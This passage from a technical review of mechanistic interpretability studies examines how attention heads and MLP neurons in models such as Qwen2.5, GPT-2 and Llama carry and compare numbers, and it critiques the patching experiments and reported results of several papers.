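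Each corrupted prompt replaced the larger number with one smaller than the other number. For example, 99 and 61 became 12 and 61, which changed the answer from 99 to 61. The two original numbers and the replacement always had different first digits and were more than 10 apart, so the tests don't show how the model distinguishes close numbers such as 47 and 45.

They first traced the residual stream, restoring the whole clean vector at one layer and one token at a time, from the first number to the end of the prompt. When they had replaced the first number, restoring the layer 13 output at the second number never produced the expected change in the model's answer. Restoring the layer 14 output there did so in 82.5% of 400 test cases. Information about the first number therefore reaches the second number's position in layer 14, well before the last token.

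The next step was to sweep the 28 heads of layer 14 at that position, and head 14 had the largest effect. This head attends to the first number regardless of that number's value. A sweep at the last token would have missed it.

Finally, they looked for the part of the head's output that matters, using distributed alignment search. This method trains a direction $v$ (of length 1) so that swapping activations along that direction alone gives the expected answer:

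$$z' = z + v\,\bigl(v \cdot (z_{\text{clean}} - z)\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the head's contribution to the residual stream in the corrupted run. The components of $z$ at right angles to $v$ keep their corrupted values. The direction they found, $v_1$, encodes the size of the first number. They found a similar direction, $u$, at the first number's own position and fitted a logarithmic curve to how the value along $u$ grows with the number. On the fitted curve, going from 10 to 20 adds as much as going from 40 to 80. The number vectors lie on a curve, as in the number helix, but swapping the component along a single straight direction is enough to change the comparison.

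This table gives the share of test cases in which the transplant produced the expected first digit when the first number was replaced. The direction $v_2$ encodes the second number.

| What they transplanted | Position | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector after layer 13 | First number | 7.2% |
| Direction $u$ after layer 13 | First number | 94.0% |
| Whole vector after layer 13 | Second number | 0% |
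| Direction $v_1$ in head 14's output | Second number | 46.0% |
| Direction $v_1$ in the residual stream before the MLP of layer 14 | Second number | 71.0% |
| Both directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, as separate swaps | Second number | 67.5% |
| Whole vector after layer 14 | Second number | 82.5% |
| One direction after layer 15 | Second number | 100% |

Swapping $v_1$ in the entire residual stream worked in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for head 14 alone, so other components probably also write information about the first number along that direction.

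The first two rows are harder to explain, because one direction succeeded far more often than the whole vector that contains it. The search trains the direction to produce the expected answer. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can find shortcuts that the model does not normally use. A direction trained on 16 examples succeeded on all of them but on only 68.8% of new ones, so they used 128 to reduce overfitting. Retraining $u$ from a different starting point gave almost the same direction. Neither check rules out a shortcut, although the agreement with the head's attention and with later neurons makes one less likely.

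### Restoring a head with part of the residual stream

Hindupur and colleagues report that restoring a single head into a corrupted residual stream has almost no effect. In their sweep, they therefore restored each head together with the clean layer-13 vector at the same position, using only the part along $v_2$ for two numbers and the whole vector for three. As a baseline, they made the same layer-13 restoration without any head, so that they could measure only the effect each head added.

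The extra restoration matters because the comparison depends on a sum. At the second number's position, the model represents the pair as

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are increasing functions. If the second term is wrong, a correct first term may not be enough to change which number looks larger.

Transplanting $v_1$ alone worked in 46% of cases, transplanting $v_2$ alone never worked, and transplanting both worked in 67.5%. The gain from adding $v_2$ is surprising because the second number was the same in both prompts. Earlier heads had probably written some information about the first number along $v_2$, so that component differed too.

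A researcher whose sweep finds nothing can try the same approach, which takes one extra run per prompt for the baseline. The method is uninformative if the baseline already restores most of the answer, because no head can then add much.

### Position and value

As described earlier, the transplant changes which position the model answers from, not the value there, so moving activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 gives 3. The next table gives more of the answers that the model wrote:

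| What they transplanted | Clean pair | Corrupted pair | Answer without transplant | Answer with transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction $u$, first number | 99, 61 | 12, 61 | 61 | 12 |
| Direction $u$, first number | 70, 55 | 33, 55 | 55 | 33 |
| Whole vector, second number | 61, 99 | 61, 12 | 61 | 12 |
| Whole vector, second number | 55, 70 | 55, 33 | 55 | 30 |
| Whole vector, second number | 71, 89 | 71, 52 | 71 | 59 |

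The last two rows are mixtures because the researchers transplanted only the vector at the number's last digit, which is a separate token in Qwen2.5. The model took the 5 of 59 from the untouched first digit of 52, and the 9 from the transplanted vector, which came from 89. Transplanting the whole vector at the second number's position produced the expected first digit in 98% of cases but the expected whole number in only 11.5%. Transplanting only $v_2$ produced them in 79% and 78.5% of cases, respectively. The whole vector contains both the last digit and the size, while the single direction $v_2$ appears to contain only the size.

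The size is enough because of how later layers use it. Some neurons in the layer 14 MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these partial results. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons, out of 37,888 in the two MLPs, that mattered when either number was replaced. These neurons help write a single direction that indicates which of the two positions holds the larger number.

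Head 14 therefore meets the definition of a number-carrying head only in a limited way, because the direction $v_1$ does not supply the digits of the answer. In an addition task, the answer itself would depend on the transplanted number.

Hindupur and colleagues therefore compared the logits of the two numbers in the corrupted prompt. In the first example, the usual logit difference would compare "9" with "6". It might rise because "6" became less likely, but it would miss the increase in the logit of "1", the clearest sign that the transplant had worked. The researchers claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them.

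With three numbers, the model spreads the comparison over more positions. At the third number, head 14 of layer 14 brings information about the first number, and head 18 brings information about the second. Replacing the second number had little effect there because the model had already compared it with the first at the second number's position. At each number, the model records whether that number is the largest so far.

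At the last token, head 27 of layer 20 then attends to the position of the maximum, so its attention depends on the result, unlike head 14's. Hindupur and colleagues leave open how the model turns the chosen position into digits.

### Years in GPT-2

To complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small uses attention heads that pass a number to MLPs. These MLPs are in layers 8 to 11, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The heads write at the last token, and the answer must be a later year that does not appear in the prompt.

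*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* tested whether the heads' values or their attention mattered more. Replacing the values with those from a prompt whose start year ends in 01 completely disrupted the circuit, but replacing the queries or keys did not. This is better evidence that the heads carry the year than an attention plot would be.

The attention is not quite constant, however. The same paper found low attention to the start year when it ended in 01. In *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9) puts a weight of 0.099 on the start year's last two digits when that year is 1102 and 0.239 when it is 1503. Restoring such a head's output can therefore bring back some of the effect of its attention pattern as well as the number it carries.

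*What Survives Distillation?* also shows that a head's location can change between related models. DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, has six layers and therefore no layer 9. Its largest effect is in layer 4, where head 1 attends to the year in a similar way. Two early heads, 0.1 and 1.5, scored 0.517 and 0.465 in DistilGPT-2, close to their scores of 0.606 and 0.557 in GPT-2.

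### Yes-or-no comparisons in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked whether different models use the same heads to compare numbers. Their prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model they chose answered at least 98% of them correctly. To corrupt a prompt, they swapped the two numbers, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They then restored each head at the last token.

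In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 of 36 stood out. Head 24.5 scored 0.37 and head 24.7 scored 0.20 on four-digit numbers, while the next head scored 0.07. The same two heads also came first for numbers with two and eight digits. These are the two highest scores in each model for four-digit numbers:

| Model | Highest head | Score | Second head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 24.7 | 0.20 |
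| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 17.11 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 20.1 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.4 | 0.23 | 13.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25.8 | 0.08 | 38.14 | 0.07 |

(For Qwen2.5-7B, the running text of the paper calls the top head 18.5, but the score table and the plots give 18.15.)

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the comparison over many heads. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head scored 2.6 times as high as its second, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B.

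Their stronger evidence comes from reducing the residual stream to its two main directions of variation and plotting the prompts. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed before the layer with the top head and separated after it. In Llama, the two groups had separated by layer 13, before the top head in layer 15, so that head may only strengthen an existing signal. But a plot of two directions can miss a difference along a direction with less variation, so mixed points do not prove that the information is absent.

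It is less clear what the Qwen heads carry. Swapping the numbers changes both of them and the answer, so a head could score high by carrying one number, both numbers or the answer. The answer seems most likely, because the main direction of each head's output separates "Yes" from "No" prompts, and adding or subtracting that direction shifted the model's preference between the two answers almost linearly.

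A different donor prompt could help show whether a head carries the first number or the verdict. Suppose the researcher takes the head's output from "Is 5000 > 3000?" and puts it into "Is 2000 > 7000?". If the head carries the first number, the model should still answer "No", because 5000 is less than 7000. If it carries the verdict, the answer should become "Yes".

Bhardia and colleagues also used path patching to look for heads that feed into the two heads in layer 24. Head 20.12 had the strongest connections, with effects of 0.15 on the route to head 24.5 and 0.10 on the route to 24.7. It is not among the ten highest-scoring heads at the last token, but it may write at an earlier token, as head 14 does in the maximum task.

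The two studies of Qwen2.5-7B need not conflict. In the maximum task, the comparison is complete by layer 15 at the second number, while Bhardia and colleagues' top head is in layer 18 and acts at the last token. That head could be retrieving the result of an earlier comparison. However, the prompts differ, and neither study tested the other's heads.

### Even-numbered heads and "9.11 against 9.8"

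Some models rank 9.11 above 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, traced this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that it depends on the prompt format. The model always failed when the prompt began with "Q:" and ended with "A:", and always succeeded with a plainer format that ended in "Answer:".

Sandoval moved attention activity from the successful format into the failing one. This corrected the answer when the activity came from layer 10, but not when it came from the neighbouring layers. Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough to fix the mistake, but seven never were, and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison.

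The experiment cannot show that these heads carry numbers, because the numbers are the same in both prompts and only the format differs. A head that responded to "Q:" could have a large effect without carrying either number.

There are also reasons to doubt the pattern of even and odd heads. Head numbers are arbitrary, and each group of four heads that share keys and values in Llama contains two even and two odd heads. Sandoval tested subsets of even and odd heads separately, so the results don't show what a mixed set of eight would do.

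The paper's account of its testing is also inconsistent. Testing every subset of each group 50 times would take about 6.6 million trials, but Sandoval reports more than 3,000 in total. The 1,000 repetitions behind the main result add little evidence, because the model generated text deterministically and should give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

There is little evidence that the repair generalises, because it has been shown to work on only one pair of numbers in one model. Sandoval tested five pairs of decimals, and the model made the mistake on two of them in the failing format. The repair always worked for 9.8 and 9.11 and never worked for 10.9 and 10.11. The other three pairs needed no repair, although Sandoval counts the intervention as successful on 80% of the pairs.

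### Differences in a number sequence

Chowdhury and colleagues studied a task in which the model must compute a value before any head can move it. They gave Llama 3.1-8B sequences of 29 comma-separated numbers. The numbers never repeat, but after the first part of the sequence, the differences between neighbouring numbers repeat in the same order. One sequence contains 411, 417 and 409, with differences of +6 and −8, and ends with 444 and 450. The last difference is +6, so the next should be −8 and the answer is 442.

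The model does this less well than its reported $R^2$ of 0.9958 suggests. Its average error over 10,000 sequences was 4.27. The differences run from −9 to 9 without 0, so repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5. The $R^2$ is high mainly because the sequences cover a wide range of values, so any guess near the last number would produce a high $R^2$. Chowdhury and colleagues ran their interventions on 100 sequences that the model had completed exactly.

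For the head experiment, the corrupted prompt was the flat sequence of 100s described earlier. They restored one head's output at the last token and measured the rise in the probability of the target answer (92 in the example). They then combined this effect with the head's attention to score each earlier token $t$:

$$\text{TI}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n \,\alpha_{n,t}\,\lVert V_{n,t} \rVert$$

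Here $\lambda_n$ is the rise in probability on sequence $n$, $\alpha_{n,t}$ is the head's attention weight on the token and $\lVert V_{n,t} \rVert$ is the length of the token's value vector. A token scores highly if influential heads read a lot from it. Five tokens stood out, in this order:

| Token position | Number in the example | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 450 | The last number, to which the model adds the difference |
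| 33 | 436 | The start of the repeated differences |
| 27 | 409 | The number whose difference, −8, comes next |
| 55 | 444 | The number needed to compute the last difference, +6 |
| 25 | 417 | The earlier number with the same difference, +6 |

Position 27 also stood out from about layer 14 onwards when they restored whole residual stream vectors. Linear probes could read the difference at that position after about layer 7. These results support the idea that the model computes each difference where it occurs, and that later attention retrieves the relevant one.

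The token scores are weaker evidence about individual heads because they rank tokens rather than heads, and $\lambda_n$ is the effect of the head's whole output. If a head takes the difference from position 27 but also attends to position 57, both tokens get credit, even if only one supplied useful information.

The corruption is also much broader than in the other traces, because it changes all 29 numbers, every difference and the repeating pattern. A restored head may carry the missing difference or a signal that the sequence repeats. Replacing only 409 with 411 would be a narrower test. It would change the difference at that position from −8 to −6 and the expected answer from 442 to 444, while leaving the rest of the pattern almost intact. The heads that mattered in this test would be better candidates for carrying the difference.

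Chowdhury and colleagues ran one narrower intervention on the original sequences, swapping the keys of positions 25 and 27 but keeping the values in place. This should make attention that would go to one position go to the other. The probability of adding the wrong difference (+6, giving 456) rose and the probability of the correct answer fell, but the correct answer remained more likely. The choice of difference therefore depends partly on the keys, which include information about position.

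### Letter counting

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found no comparable heads for counting letters. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Simple probes could read the count at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, so the models represented it. Accuracy was lower at the prompt's last token, which suggests that some of the information doesn't reach that token.

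To look for heads that move the count, they changed the word, the letter or both. For example, replacing "apple" with "ada" changes the number of a's from one to two. They restored each head separately and averaged the results over 1,000 samples. No head had a strong and consistent effect. Heads in many layers restored less than 5%, and one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the answer worse by 10% to 15%. They also examined the attention of heads that scored 0.3 or more but found no interpretable pattern. These scores imply that some heads had larger effects in certain tests.

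Their averaging probably didn't dilute a strong effect, because they weighted each score by its absolute size, so a few large scores count more than many small ones. If nine scores are 0.02 and one is 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.07 and the weighted average is 0.37.

The larger problem is that the models could not do the task. One, two and three were equally common answers, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model favoured the correct answer on the clean prompt, but for a model that always answers "1", this mostly selects prompts whose answer is 1. They may therefore have found no specialised head because the models never complete the computation, and the finding is weak evidence about how a model that counts well moves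 the result.

Studies of other counting tasks have found more specialised heads. *Counting Circuits* (2026) restored heads one at a time in a model that counts objects in images, and 43 of 784 (5.5%) passed a threshold of 0.05. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examined how a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Three heads in layer 18 read from the word that gives the unit of length. One has its largest output early in the sentence, one in the middle and one near the end. The evidence for these three heads is the size of their outputs, which is weaker than a restoration test.

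A count can also be spread over several heads. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. Several heads in the first two layers each contribute part of the count, and different heads specialise in different ranges of positions. Each head roughly estimates the count from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, then corrects for unusually short or long tokens. The sum of their outputs gives the model its count. Restoring heads one at a time, as Datta and colleagues did, might show only a small effect for each head in such a group, even though the group works well.
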